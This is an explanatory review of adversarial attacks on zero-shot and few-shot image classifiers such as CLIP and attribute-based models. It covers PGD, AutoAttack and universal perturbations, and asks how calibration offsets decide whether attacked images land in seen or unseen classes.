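# Zero-shot and few-shot classification under attack: when adversarial inputs receive unseen or rare labels

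## What are zero-shot and few-shot classifiers, and what is an adversarial input?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, an email or a record of network traffic, to one of a list of labels. Developers normally train it on many examples of every label. A zero-shot classifier can assign labels for which it had no labelled training examples, and a few-shot classifier can assign labels for which it had only a handful. As with other modern machine learning models, someone can make either kind give a wrong label by deliberately altering an input, often too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial input, and the label it receives is its destination label.

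Zero-shot classifiers do without examples mostly because labelled data is expensive to collect. ImageNet-22k, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, holds 14 million images in 21,814 classes (Peng, Ye and colleagues, *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning*, 2025), but for many classes worth recognising, nobody has gathered anything comparable.

### How a classifier scores a class it has no examples of

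Almost every classifier computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. In an ordinary neural network, the score for "horse" depends on weights tuned during training on pictures of horses. A class with no training pictures has no such weights, so a zero-shot classifier computes the score by comparing the input with a description of the class.

Suppose a developer has thousands of labelled photographs of horses and cows but none of zebras. Horse and cow are seen classes, and zebra is an unseen class. The oldest way to add the zebra is through attributes, which *Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Lampert and colleagues, 2017) defines as shared and nameable visual properties of objects. An expert lists each animal's attributes, including the zebra's, which are horse-like and striped. The network learns to estimate attributes from pixels by training on the horses and cows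 (and, in a real system, on dozens of other animals, some of them striped). Given a new photograph, it estimates the attributes and picks the class whose list matches best.

"Best" usually means the highest cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers, treated as arrows, point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The value is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. In an invented example with three attributes, the network estimates (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) for a photograph of a zebra, which scores as follows.

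| Class | Horse-like | Stripes | Horns | Cosine with the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse (seen) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Cow (seen) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Zebra (unseen) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |

The best match is zebra, although the network was trained without any labelled zebras. Real attribute lists are longer. The standard test set, Animals with Attributes 2 (AWA2), describes 50 animals by 85 attributes, and researchers usually treat 40 of the animals as seen and 10 as unseen. Two other common test sets are CUB, with 200 bird species and 312 attributes, and SUN, with 717 kinds of scene and 102 attributes. Many systems learn a single function that scores how well an image matches an attribute list, instead of estimating the attributes separately.

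Image–text models use ordinary language instead of the expert's list. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. It has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns text into a vector of the same length. Its developers trained them together on some 400 million captioned images from the web so that matching images and captions receive similar vectors. To build a classifier, a user writes one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a horse", "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a zebra", and CLIP assigns the image to the sentence with the highest cosine similarity. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports 76.2% accuracy on the standard ImageNet test for the best version, equal to the original ResNet-50, a conventional network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures.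 The wording of the sentences also affects accuracy. Using "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare class name added 1.3 points, partly because a bare word can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has one "crane" class for the construction machine and another for the bird.

CLIP's developers use "zero-shot" more broadly than the older literature does, to describe performance on unseen datasets and not strictly on unseen object categories. A class such as "zebra" can count as unseen because CLIP had no labelled training set for the task at hand, even though zebras surely appear among its 400 million captioned training images. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compares the accuracy of CLIP-type models on 17 classification datasets with how often each concept occurs in the pretraining data. It concludes that frequency largely determines performance, and that steady gains in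 accuracy require exponentially more examples. A class that is formally unseen by CLIP can therefore be very common in its pretraining data or almost absent from it.

### Few examples, rare classes and the choice among all labels

A few-shot classifier learns its new class from examples, but very few. In the usual terms, the labelled examples form the support set and the inputs awaiting a label are queries. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, introduced the simplest design. A network turns every support image into a vector. The average of a class's vectors is its prototype:

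cₖ = (1/|Sₖ|) Σ f(xᵢ)

where Sₖ is the set of support examples of class k and f is the network. A query goes to the class with the nearest prototype, so the score here is a distance with its sign reversed. Three photographs of zebras are enough to make a zebra prototype, without any retraining. With one photograph, the prototype is simply the vector of that photograph, quirks and all. On miniImageNet, a benchmark of small photographs, the method picked the right class out of five in 49.4% of cases with one example per class and in 68.2% with five. Snell and colleagues also built a zero-shot version, in which a second network computes the prototype from a description of the class. Attributes, captions and examples are in this respect interchangeable: each yields a vector that stands for the class, and the input goes to whichever vector it most resembles.

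Rare classes (tail classes) differ from few-shot classes in when their examples arrive. A few-shot class is added after the main training, with only a handful of examples. A rare class is present from the start but far outnumbered, as zebras would be in a training set of 10,000 horses, 8,000 cows and twelve zebras. Such imbalance is normal in large collections of scenes and species. Common classes (head classes) supply more images and so cause more of the updates to the network during training. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) reports that the weights, and often the confidence scores, come to reflect how frequent each class was. Researchers therefore report accuracy separately for classes with many, a medium number of and few examples.

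Zero-shot classifiers also tend to favour the classes they saw in training. Early tests did not reveal this bias because they used the classic zero-shot setting, where every test image belongs to an unseen class and the system chooses only among unseen classes. A deployed system may encounter images from seen classes too, so Xian and colleagues recommend the generalized zero-shot setting, where the right answer may be a seen or an unseen class and the system must choose among all of them. Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu (2020), in *A Deep Dive into Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning*, tested one well-known attribute-based model on AWA2 before attacking it. It labelled 62.0% of unseen-class images correctly when it could choose only among unseen classes, but 15.3% when it could also choose seen classes. Its accuracy on seen classes was 78.8%. Researchers summarise the seen and unseen accuracies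 by their harmonic mean, here 25.7%, which is low if either figure is low. The common remedy is to subtract a fixed amount, the calibration offset γ, from every seen-class score so that unseen classes can score highest.

### Adversarial perturbations

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that a "hardly perceptible" change to an image could make a network misclassify it. They found the change by searching for the one that most increased the network's error. The same change could fool a different network trained on different data, which suggested that the weakness was not specific to one model.

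In the attribute example, the network might estimate (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) for a photograph of a horse, so that horse scores 0.99 and zebra 0.78. An attacker then adjusts the pixels until the estimate for stripes rises to 0.5 and the others do not change. Zebra now scores 0.96 and horse 0.87, so the label changes to zebra, though a person would see no stripes on the animal.

Researchers define "slightly altered" by a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change an attacker may make to any colour value of any pixel. These values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 allows a shift of at most eight steps per value and ε = 1/255 a shift of one. Some attacks limit the overall size of the change instead. For an image x with correct label c, an altered image z is adversarial if none of its colour values differs from x's by more than ε, it is still a valid image, and the classifier scores some label other than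 c highest.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label, such as zebra. The available labels matter as much as the attacker's aim. When a test offers only unseen classes, every successful attack produces an unseen label, whatever the attacker wanted. The resulting label is informative only in the generalized setting, which offers both seen and unseen classes.

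Attackers also differ in what they know. With white-box access, they have the network's architecture and weights, and can compute exactly how each pixel affects each score. With black-box access, they can only submit inputs and observe outputs, or craft an attack on their own model and hope it also works on the target. Most studies assume white-box access, since a defence that works against a fully informed attacker should also work against a less informed one.

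Few-shot classifiers can also be attacked through the support set. *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* (Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, 2022) distinguishes attacks on a query, which corrupt one answer, from attacks on the support set, which corrupt the classifier's representation of the class and therefore many later answers.

### PGD, AutoAttack and robust accuracy

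The standard way of finding a perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made popular. It needs a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and the gradient of that loss, which gives the direction in which to nudge each pixel to make the answer worse still. PGD has three steps:

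1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Move every pixel a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Wherever the total change now exceeds ε, cut it back to ε (the "projection"), then return to step 2.

In symbols, xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))), where L is the loss, y is the correct label, and Π cuts the result back to within the allowed limit. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one large step of the same kind.

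Mądry and colleagues gave a reason to trust PGD as a test. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This led them to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better, so they used PGD to strengthen adversarial training, an existing defence in which the network learns from attacked images. Earlier researchers had often added FGSM images to the training data, but Mądry and colleagues replaced the clean images with PGD images.

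The conjecture overstated how well PGD worked as people ran it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy. When a network gives the right label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. They showed this on a published defence for small photographs. PGD barely lowered its accuracy until they divided all the network's scores by a constant, which doesn't change any of its decisions.

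Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are improved versions of PGD with different losses, one searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and one, Square Attack, uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 models from 35 papers and found lower robustness than the papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, the drop exceeded ten percentage points. AutoAttack has since become the standard test. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench, a public leaderboard covering more than 120 defended models, reports AutoAttack results.

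Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly after a stated attack. It means little without the attack's name and budget. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, measured CLIP on 14 datasets with a budget of ε = 1/255. Average accuracy was 62.03% on clean images, 3.06% under PGD and 0.05% under AutoAttack. They also tested TGA-ZSR, a version of CLIP that its developers had trained further on adversarial images to make it more robust. Its accuracy was 37.93% under PGD, which on its own would suggest real protection, but only 0.07% under AutoAttack.

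A smaller problem is that attacking images the model already misclassifies can make it look more accurate under a stronger attack. Yucel and colleagues attacked every test image, including those the model already had wrong. On AWA2, in the classic zero-shot setting, accuracy under FGSM rose from 14.8% to 16.4% when they raised the budget from 0.01 to 0.1, mainly because the stronger perturbation changed some wrong labels to the right one. Even when measured carefully, robust accuracy doesn't show which wrong label an attacked image receives. A classifier that labels every attacked horse a cow gets the same score of zero on those images as one that labels them all zebras.

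### Altered inputs and inputs of a new kind

So far the adversarial input has been a picture of something the system knows, such as a horse, that an attacker has altered to push the system towards a class with few or no training examples. Security researchers worry at least as much about new kinds of input. A zero-day attack on a computer network, for example, uses a method nobody has recorded before. The intruder doesn't need to tamper with anything to confuse the detector, because the traffic is of a kind absent from the training data and the detector may have no label for it.

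Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, explain that conventional classifiers recognise the kinds of attack they were trained on but struggle with others. Anomaly detectors learn only what harmless traffic looks like and flag everything else. In principle they can catch any attack, but they also flag unfamiliar harmless traffic, and these false alarms make them impractical. The paper's proposed method learns from both harmless traffic and known attacks. On a public dataset, it beat earlier models by 0.00007 on known attacks and by 0.061 on unfamiliar (zero-day) attacks, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation, so nearly all the room for improvement was on zero-day attacks.

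How a system should handle a new kind of input depends on whether it has a suitable label to assign. If one of its label descriptions fits the input, the problem is zero-shot classification. *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection* (2021) frames attack detection this way, with known attacks as the seen classes and zero-day attacks as the unseen ones. If no description fits, the best available answer is "none of the above". Open-set recognition is the task of giving that answer when no label fits while still classifying familiar inputs correctly.

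An unseen or unfamiliar label can therefore be either an error or the correct answer. When an attacker alters an image of a horse, "zebra" may be the error they wanted. But a new kind of intrusion should be assigned to an unseen class or "none of the above", and the danger is that the classifier gives it a well-known label, especially "harmless".

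## Which labels do adversarial inputs end up with?

Most robustness studies report only how many answers an attack makes wrong. The few that also record the new labels find them very unevenly distributed. A single perturbation designed to work on every image sends most images to one or a few labels, while a perturbation computed for one image usually leads to a class the model already ranked highly. For seen and unseen classes, the main evidence is a 2020 experiment by Yucel and colleagues. Much of the apparently strong shift towards seen classes in that experiment disappears after adjusting for the number of seen labels the model could choose from.

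### One perturbation for every image

PGD computes a new perturbation for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that searches for a single pattern that changes the label of almost any image. It goes through a set of images, 10,000 in the main experiment. Whenever the current pattern fails on an image, the algorithm uses an earlier attack, DeepFool, to find the smallest extra change that would alter the label, then adds that change to the pattern and trims the result to the allowed size. When each colour value could change by at most 10 steps, the patterns changed the labels of 78% to 94% of ImageNet validation images, depending on the network. In a separate test that limited the total size of the change, a universal pattern altered 85% of labels, while random noise of the same size altered about 10%.

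The attack algorithm does not target a particular wrong label. For one network, GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph with an arrow from each label to the label that most of its images received after the attack. The arrows formed separate clusters, and nearly all the arrows within a cluster pointed to the same label. The researchers call these labels "dominant labels" and hypothesize that they occupy large regions of image space, which would make them good candidates for fooling most images.

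Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022) later measured this concentration in *FG-UAP* with the dominance ratio, the share of attacked images that receive the most frequent label or labels. Their attack doesn't use labels. It only pushes the network's internal vector for the attacked image, taken just before the final scores, as far as possible from the clean image's vector. Across nine ImageNet networks, 35% to 93% of attacked images received the most frequent label, compared with 0.1% if the images were spread evenly over the 1,000 labels. The five most frequent labels together accounted for 61% to 96%.

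For three of the nine networks, the top label was the same: brain coral. It was also an unusually easy label to reach on purpose. When Ye and colleagues aimed perturbations at chosen labels on one of those networks, 94% of images became brain coral, against 73% to 84% for ten labels picked at random. How often a label occurs in training cannot explain this, because ImageNet's training set has roughly equal numbers of pictures per label. (Unbalanced training sets raise a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

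The large-regions hypothesis did poorly in the one direct test. *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2020) tested a network that sorted short recordings into ten spoken commands, such as "left" and "stop", plus "silence" and "unknown". The network labelled all of a million random sounds "silence", so if the size of a label's region decided where adversarial inputs end up, "silence" should have been the dominant label. Yet practically none of the recordings that universal perturbations caused the network to misclassify received that label. Random sounds are nothing like speech, so "left" or "unknown" could still hold large regions close to real recordings, but size alone is clearly a poor guide.

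In nine of ten runs, the dominant label was "left", "unknown" or both. "Unknown" is the closest this system has to "none of the above", and the attack reached it without targeting it. When Vadillo and colleagues barred the algorithm from moving towards "left", "unknown" became dominant in nine of ten runs. When they barred both, "up", "right" and "go" became dominant. The average share of recordings fooled fell only from 38% to 34%, so other labels worked nearly as well.

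A better-supported explanation is that the network classifies the perturbation as an example of the dominant label. When Vadillo and colleagues fed the perturbation to the network on its own, the network assigned it the dominant label with high confidence. As the algorithm refined the perturbation, this confidence rose together with the share of recordings that moved to that label (correlation 0.91). Ye and colleagues also found that the perturbation's own label matched the most frequent label in all nine networks. Zhang (2021), in *Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack*, found that the average scores of attacked images were roughly proportional to the scores of the perturbation alone.

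Studies of universal perturbations aimed at a chosen label fit this account. According to *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025), these perturbations make the network reach high confidence in its answer at an earlier stage of processing, as their features dominate those of the image. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) magnified such perturbations and could recognise dog heads, birds and the outlines of cars. They found no recognisable objects in perturbations made for a single image.

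On this view, some labels dominate because the network is more sensitive to their features. To test this, Vadillo and colleagues built, for each of the twelve labels, the small perturbation that the network would most confidently assign to that label. The perturbations for "left" and "unknown" fooled the network on 33% and 30% of recordings, while those for the other ten labels fooled it on 17% to 26%.

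How easily an attack reaches a label also depends on the network. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used CLIP to build universal perturbations aimed at particular labels and tested them on seven other classifiers of small photographs. On average, perturbations aimed at "bicycle" succeeded on 94% of images, but those aimed at "road" succeeded on only 41%. The paper attributes this gap to networks recognising some classes by robust features, such as colour, that a small perturbation can hardly imitate. But the success rate for "road" was 93% on one vision transformer and 15% on a ResNet.

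### Perturbations made for one image

A perturbation made for a single image can exploit that image's particular features, and the new label is then usually close to the old one. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, attacked 19,025 images that seven networks all classified correctly. They used PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), which searches for a small change that puts a wrong label ahead by a set margin. They built each adversarial image on one network and collected 289,244 that changed the label on another.

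Of these, 71.1% received a label that the fooled network had ranked among its top five for the clean image, and 59.6% received one from its top three. The new label was often a closely related class. Images of dogs and their relatives received another label from that group 84.6% of the time, although the group makes up only about 13% of the other labels. Bird images were labeled as another kind of bird 71.4% of the time, compared with about 6% if labels were chosen uniformly at random. Ozbulak and colleagues therefore argue that many apparent attack successes are plausible mistakes, such as confusing one brown dog breed with another.

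These figures come from attacks that transferred from one network to another, with a large PGD budget of 38/255. An attacker with white-box access could aim for a distant label instead. Still, even universal perturbations can preserve some of the relationships between labels. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) found a few dominant labels on VOC2012, a small photograph collection, but images also tended to move between related labels such as cat and dog.

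For a zero-shot classifier, the nearest neighbour may be a seen or an unseen class.

### Seen and unseen classes in the 2020 experiment

Yucel and colleagues set out to find which kind of class it would be. They chose a well-established model, attribute label embedding, which scores an image x against a class y as

F(x, y) = θ(x)ᵀ W φ(y)

Here θ(x) is the vector that a standard image network, ResNet-101, computes from the picture, φ(y) is the class's list of attributes, and W is a grid of weights that links the two. Training on seen classes sets W, while the image network stays fixed. The model had no calibration offset to correct its bias toward seen classes. Yucel and colleagues did not test newer systems that generate artificial training images for the unseen classes, because attacking those would partly have tested the image generator.

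The experiments used the three standard datasets, CUB (150 seen and 50 unseen bird species), SUN (645 seen and 72 unseen scenes) and AWA2 (40 seen and 10 unseen animals), with the splits from Xian and colleagues. Xian and colleagues had noticed that some earlier splits treated several classes as unseen even though the image network had already trained on them. For example, six of the ten unseen animals in the predecessor of AWA2 were ImageNet classes. The new splits avoid this overlap.

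The attacks were FGSM, DeepFool and an untargeted version of C&W, all with white-box access. The largest FGSM setting left visible marks. DeepFool repeatedly estimates the nearest border between two labels and steps across it, while C&W runs a longer search for a small change that crosses a border.

On CUB, the weakest DeepFool setting reduced accuracy by similar proportions on seen and unseen classes. Accuracy on seen classes fell from 64.6% to 19.1%, a relative loss of 70%, and accuracy on unseen classes fell from 25.6% to 9.1%, a relative loss of 64%. Seen classes lost more percentage points (45.5 versus 16.5), mainly because their accuracy was higher before the attack.

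Low accuracies looked even more robust because attacks also corrected mistakes, as FGSM did on AWA2. An attack that pushes a misclassified image across the nearest decision boundary may well give it the right label. The clearest case is the weakest C&W setting on AWA2, where accuracy on unseen classes fell only from 15.3% to 15.2%, even though the attack turned 81% of the correct answers wrong. It also turned 16% of the wrong answers right. In every 100 images of unseen animals, it spoiled about 12 of the 15 correct answers and corrected about 14 of the 85 wrong ones.

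Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu (2022), in *How Robust are Discriminatively Trained Zero-Shot Learning Models?*, later named this the pseudo-robustness effect. It disappeared when they attacked only images the model had classified correctly, although seen and unseen classes still behaved differently.

Yucel and colleagues examined the images whose label changed under attack. Of those from seen classes, 80% to 93% moved to another seen class, depending on the dataset and attack. Of those from unseen classes, 69% to 88% moved to a seen class. They attribute this to the model's bias towards seen classes, since it trained only on those and is more confident about them.

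However, most of the available labels are seen classes, so a bias toward them should show up as a rate above chance. On AWA2, an image of a seen animal has 49 possible wrong labels, 39 of them seen, so choosing among them at random would give a seen label 80% of the time. For an unseen animal, 40 of the 49 wrong labels are seen, or 82%.

Corrections also distort the comparison, because a corrected image always receives a label from its own group, seen or unseen. The columns marked "wrong labels only" are rough estimates that leave corrections out.

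| Dataset | Seen label by chance | Seen-class images: all changes | Seen-class images: wrong labels only | Unseen-class images: all changes | Unseen-class images: wrong labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 75% | 80–84% | 78–80% | 69–76% | 83–85% |
| SUN | 90% | 90% | 88–89% | 78–84% | 88–92% |
| AWA2 | 80–82% | 91–93% | 90–92% | 75–88% | 92–96% |

In the published figures, seen-class images went to seen classes clearly more often than chance on AWA2, by a smaller margin on CUB, and no more often than chance on SUN. Unseen-class images went to seen classes less often than chance on SUN, and about as often as chance on the other two datasets. By this measure, the bias towards seen classes hardly applies to unseen-class images.

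In the weakest C&W setting on SUN, 22% of the label changes among unseen-class images ended in an unseen class, about twice the 10% expected by chance. Corrections, which change a wrong label to the right one, account for the excess. In every 100 such images, about 71 changed label, and about 10 of those changes were corrections, which make up 13 of the 22 percentage points. Of the changes to a wrong label, about a tenth ended in an unseen class, as chance predicts.

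The same arithmetic puts unseen-class images on AWA2 well above chance. It is only approximate, because the published percentages are averages over classes and leave out classes with no correct answers. It also covers only five of the six attack settings in the published table. For both kinds of image, it shows a marked pull towards seen classes on AWA2, a weaker one on CUB and none on SUN.

Seen and unseen classes differ most on AWA2, and the 2022 paper suggests training data as a possible reason. AWA2 has nearly 600 training images per seen class, while CUB has about 47 and SUN about 16. Unseen classes have none, so the gap in training data is widest on AWA2.

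The model was also biased toward seen classes before any attack. On AWA2, when it could choose from both seen and unseen classes, it assigned a seen class to about three quarters of the images it had labeled correctly when limited to unseen classes.

Images with ordinary damage end up with labels similar to those of attacked images. In the 2022 paper, Yucel and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and weather effects, to the same model and datasets. Among the AWA2 images that changed label, 93% to 96% of seen animals went to another seen class, and 88% to 92% of unseen animals went to a seen class. Corruption has no target class, so the new labels in these tests mostly reflect the model's own preferences. Corruption corrected only 2% to 6% of the wrong answers on unseen classes, compared with 5% to 24% for the attacks, which would explain why more unseen animals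 ended up in seen classes under corruption. For corruption, the paper lists the unequal numbers of seen and unseen classes as a cause alongside bias, but it does not separate their effects.

The experiment does not identify which individual labels the images were assigned, so it cannot show whether zero-shot classifiers also have dominant labels. Its results also apply only to a model without a calibration offset. Peng and colleagues examined the role of calibration offsets under attack in 2025.

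### CLIP

No comparable tally seems to exist for CLIP. A formally unseen class can be common in CLIP's pretraining data, so a useful tally would have to sort the labels that adversarial inputs receive by how often each concept occurs in that data.

*CLIPure* (2025) compared CLIP's vectors for clean and attacked images with its vectors for related words. For clean images, the best-matching word was only slightly more similar to the image than the next word was. Attacked images had abnormally high similarity to the wrong category, which ranked first by a wide margin.

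Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025) report in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* that attacks often lowered CLIP's uncertainty along with its accuracy, although a model would be expected to become less certain as its inputs get harder. The type of attack probably affects this. DeepFool stops once the label has changed, which leaves the image just across the decision boundary. PGD keeps raising the loss until its steps run out, and can push the image deep into the wrong class.

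## Why can the same attack push inputs towards unseen classes in one system and seen classes in another?

The difference depends largely on the calibration offset γ, which developers choose before any attack. It sets how far a seen class's score must exceed those of the unseen classes before the system will choose it. The model that Yucel and colleagues attacked in 2020 had no offset, and most of the labels that changed became seen classes. In 2025 Peng and colleagues attacked models whose offsets suited clean images. Accuracy on seen classes fell to zero, while two of the three models kept part of their accuracy on unseen classes. They concluded that the attack had moved nearly every image into an unseen class, but their figures only partly support this, mainly on AWA2.

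### The bias and the offset

Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*, measured the bias towards seen classes in five older zero-shot methods. On AwA, the predecessor of AWA2, the best method labelled 73.4% of unseen-class images correctly when it could choose only among the ten unseen animals. Adding the forty seen animals as options cut that accuracy to 0.4%, while accuracy on seen classes stayed at 81.0%. With all fifty classes available, none of the five methods exceeded 9.5% on unseen classes.

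The cause is that training includes no images of unseen classes. Photographs of cows teach a network to give "horse" a low score when the animal is a cow. If zebras are unseen, the network never learns to do the same for them, so it gives "horse" a high score on anything horse-like. Chao and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers with labelled examples of all 2,000 classes in a subset of ImageNet, and those classifiers were well balanced without any correction.

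Chao and colleagues proposed the remedy that most later systems use, under the name calibrated stacking:

ŷ = argmax over all classes c of [ f_c(x) − γ · 𝟙(c is seen) ]

Here f_c(x) is the score of class c for the input x, and 𝟙(c is seen) equals 1 for a seen class and 0 for an unseen one. At γ = 0 the system picks the class with the highest raw score. As γ grows towards infinity, the system chooses among unseen classes only, as in the classic zero-shot setting. As γ falls towards minus infinity, it chooses among seen classes only, like an ordinary classifier. Chao and colleagues suggest thinking of γ as a prior belief about how likely an input is to come from an unseen class.

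Equivalently, the rule compares γ with the seen lead, which is the best seen score minus the best unseen score. The system gives a seen label when the lead is greater than γ and an unseen label when it is smaller. Subtracting γ from every seen score doesn't change the order among the seen classes, so γ only affects whether the system picks the best seen class or the best unseen one.

A higher γ raises accuracy on unseen classes and lowers it on seen classes, so Chao and colleagues compute both accuracies at every γ and plot one against the other to get the seen–unseen curve. The area under this curve, between 0 and 1, measures how well a model does across all values of γ. Their best method reached an area of 0.583 on AwA.

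There are other ways to handle the bias. Kwon and AlRegib (2022), in *A Gating Model for Bias Calibration in Generalized Zero-shot Learning*, train a gate that first predicts whether an input belongs to a seen or an unseen class, then passes it to one of two separate classifiers, so that the biased scores never compete. In the 2016 comparison, two earlier detectors of this sort did worse than the plain offset, with areas of 0.424 and 0.373 for the same underlying classifier. (Work on rare classes uses a similar offset, set by how often each class occurs in training, which a later section covers.)

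### One attack, two labels

The scores in this example are invented. Horse and cow are seen classes and zebra is unseen. An attacker has altered one photograph of a horse and one of a zebra, and the table gives the scores after subtracting γ.

| Attacked image | γ | Horse | Cow | Zebra | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0 | 7.6 | 7.0 | 6.0 | Horse (right) |
| Horse | 0.8 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 6.0 | Horse (right) |
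| Horse | 2 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 6.0 | Zebra (wrong) |
| Zebra | 0 | 7.9 | 5.0 | 6.6 | Horse (wrong) |
| Zebra | 0.8 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 6.6 | Horse (wrong) |
| Zebra | 2 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 6.6 | Zebra (right) |

With γ = 2 the system labels both images zebra, so it gets only the zebra right. With γ = 0.8 it labels both horse, so it gets only the horse right. The network, the images and the attack are the same. A researcher who tested only the first setting would report that the attack pushes inputs into unseen classes, and one who tested only the second would report that it pushes them into seen classes.

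An offset that favours unseen classes, if chosen for clean images, tends to make attacks push inputs towards those classes. On a clean photograph of a horse, the seen class "horse" might lead the unseen class "zebra" by 5 points, so an offset of 2 does no harm. If an attack lowers the score for "horse" until the lead is only 1.6, the offset exceeds the lead and the label flips to "zebra". On a photograph of a zebra, the same offset protects the correct label, because the attack has to lift a seen class more than 2 points above "zebra" before the label becomes a seen one.

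The seen lead is 1.6 on the horse and 1.3 on the zebra, so any γ between 1.3 and 1.6, such as 1.5, labels both photographs correctly. But finding such a value requires knowing which photograph shows which animal.

### The experiment of 2025

Peng and colleagues tested three attribute-based models, each built on a different kind of image network. ReZSL, from *Rebalanced Zero-shot Learning* (2022), uses a convolutional network and gives extra weight in training to the attributes it estimates badly. PSVMA, from *Progressive Semantic-Visual Mutual Adaption for Generalized Zero-Shot Learning* (2023), uses a vision transformer and adapts the attribute descriptions to each image. *ZeroMamba* (2024) introduced the third, which uses a state-space model, a type of network that processes an image's patches as a sequence. All three compare attribute lists by cosine similarity. The datasets were again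 AWA2, CUB and SUN.

On clean AWA2 images, the best offsets were 3.8 for ReZSL, 2.8 for PSVMA and 0.1 for ZeroMamba. These offsets cannot be compared across models because they depend on the scale of each model's scores. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so a seen class cannot outscore an unseen class by more than 2, and an offset of 3.8 on plain cosines would send every image to an unseen class. ReZSL and PSVMA first multiply the cosine by a scaling factor, which is missing from the decision formula in the 2025 paper. PSVMA is also trained with a penalty that pulls the average and spread of seen and unseen scores together, but it still needed an offset.

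The ordinary attack was PGD with one, five or ten steps. Peng and colleagues give no value for the perturbation budget ε, so the number of steps is the only measure of the attack's strength, and their accuracies cannot be compared with those of other studies. One step had little effect, but five steps reduced accuracy in the classic setting to 0.1% or less for every model on every dataset.

In the generalized setting, however, five attack steps at the original offset (γ = 3.8) cut ReZSL's accuracy on AWA2 from 84.8% to 0 on seen classes, but only from 61.1% to 37.5% on unseen classes. Peng and colleagues then lowered γ to 0.8 and evaluated the same attacked images again. Accuracy rose to 35.9% on seen classes and fell to 31.5% on unseen classes. Their harmonic mean rose from 0 to 33.6%, compared with 71.0% on clean images. Peng and colleagues call the original collapse a "spurious attack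 success".

Even the one-step attack shifted predictions towards unseen classes. At the original offset, it lowered ReZSL's seen accuracy on AWA2 from 84.8% to 74.4% and raised unseen accuracy from 61.1% to 64.0%. With the offset γ reset to 3.0, the figures were 84.3% and 60.6%, almost the same as on clean images. So the weak attack had mostly reduced the seen classes' lead over the unseen ones, with little damage to the model's ability to tell animals apart.

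The next table gives the harmonic mean of seen and unseen accuracy, in per cent, after five steps. The last column shows results for a second attack, the class-bias attack, which Peng and colleagues designed to work however γ is reset.

| Model | Dataset | Clean | Ordinary attack, original γ | Ordinary attack, best γ | Class-bias attack, best γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReZSL | AWA2 | 71.0 | 0.0 | 33.6 | 4.1 |
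| ReZSL | CUB | 72.9 | 0.0 | 17.4 | 8.7 |
| ReZSL | SUN | 39.2 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| PSVMA | AWA2 | 76.5 | 0.0 | 33.0 | 8.7 |
| PSVMA | CUB | 74.0 | 0.1 | 20.2 | 3.4 |
| PSVMA | SUN | 52.4 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 2.6 |
| ZeroMamba | AWA2 | 73.0 | 0.3 | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| ZeroMamba | CUB | 65.2 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| ZeroMamba | SUN | 42.4 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

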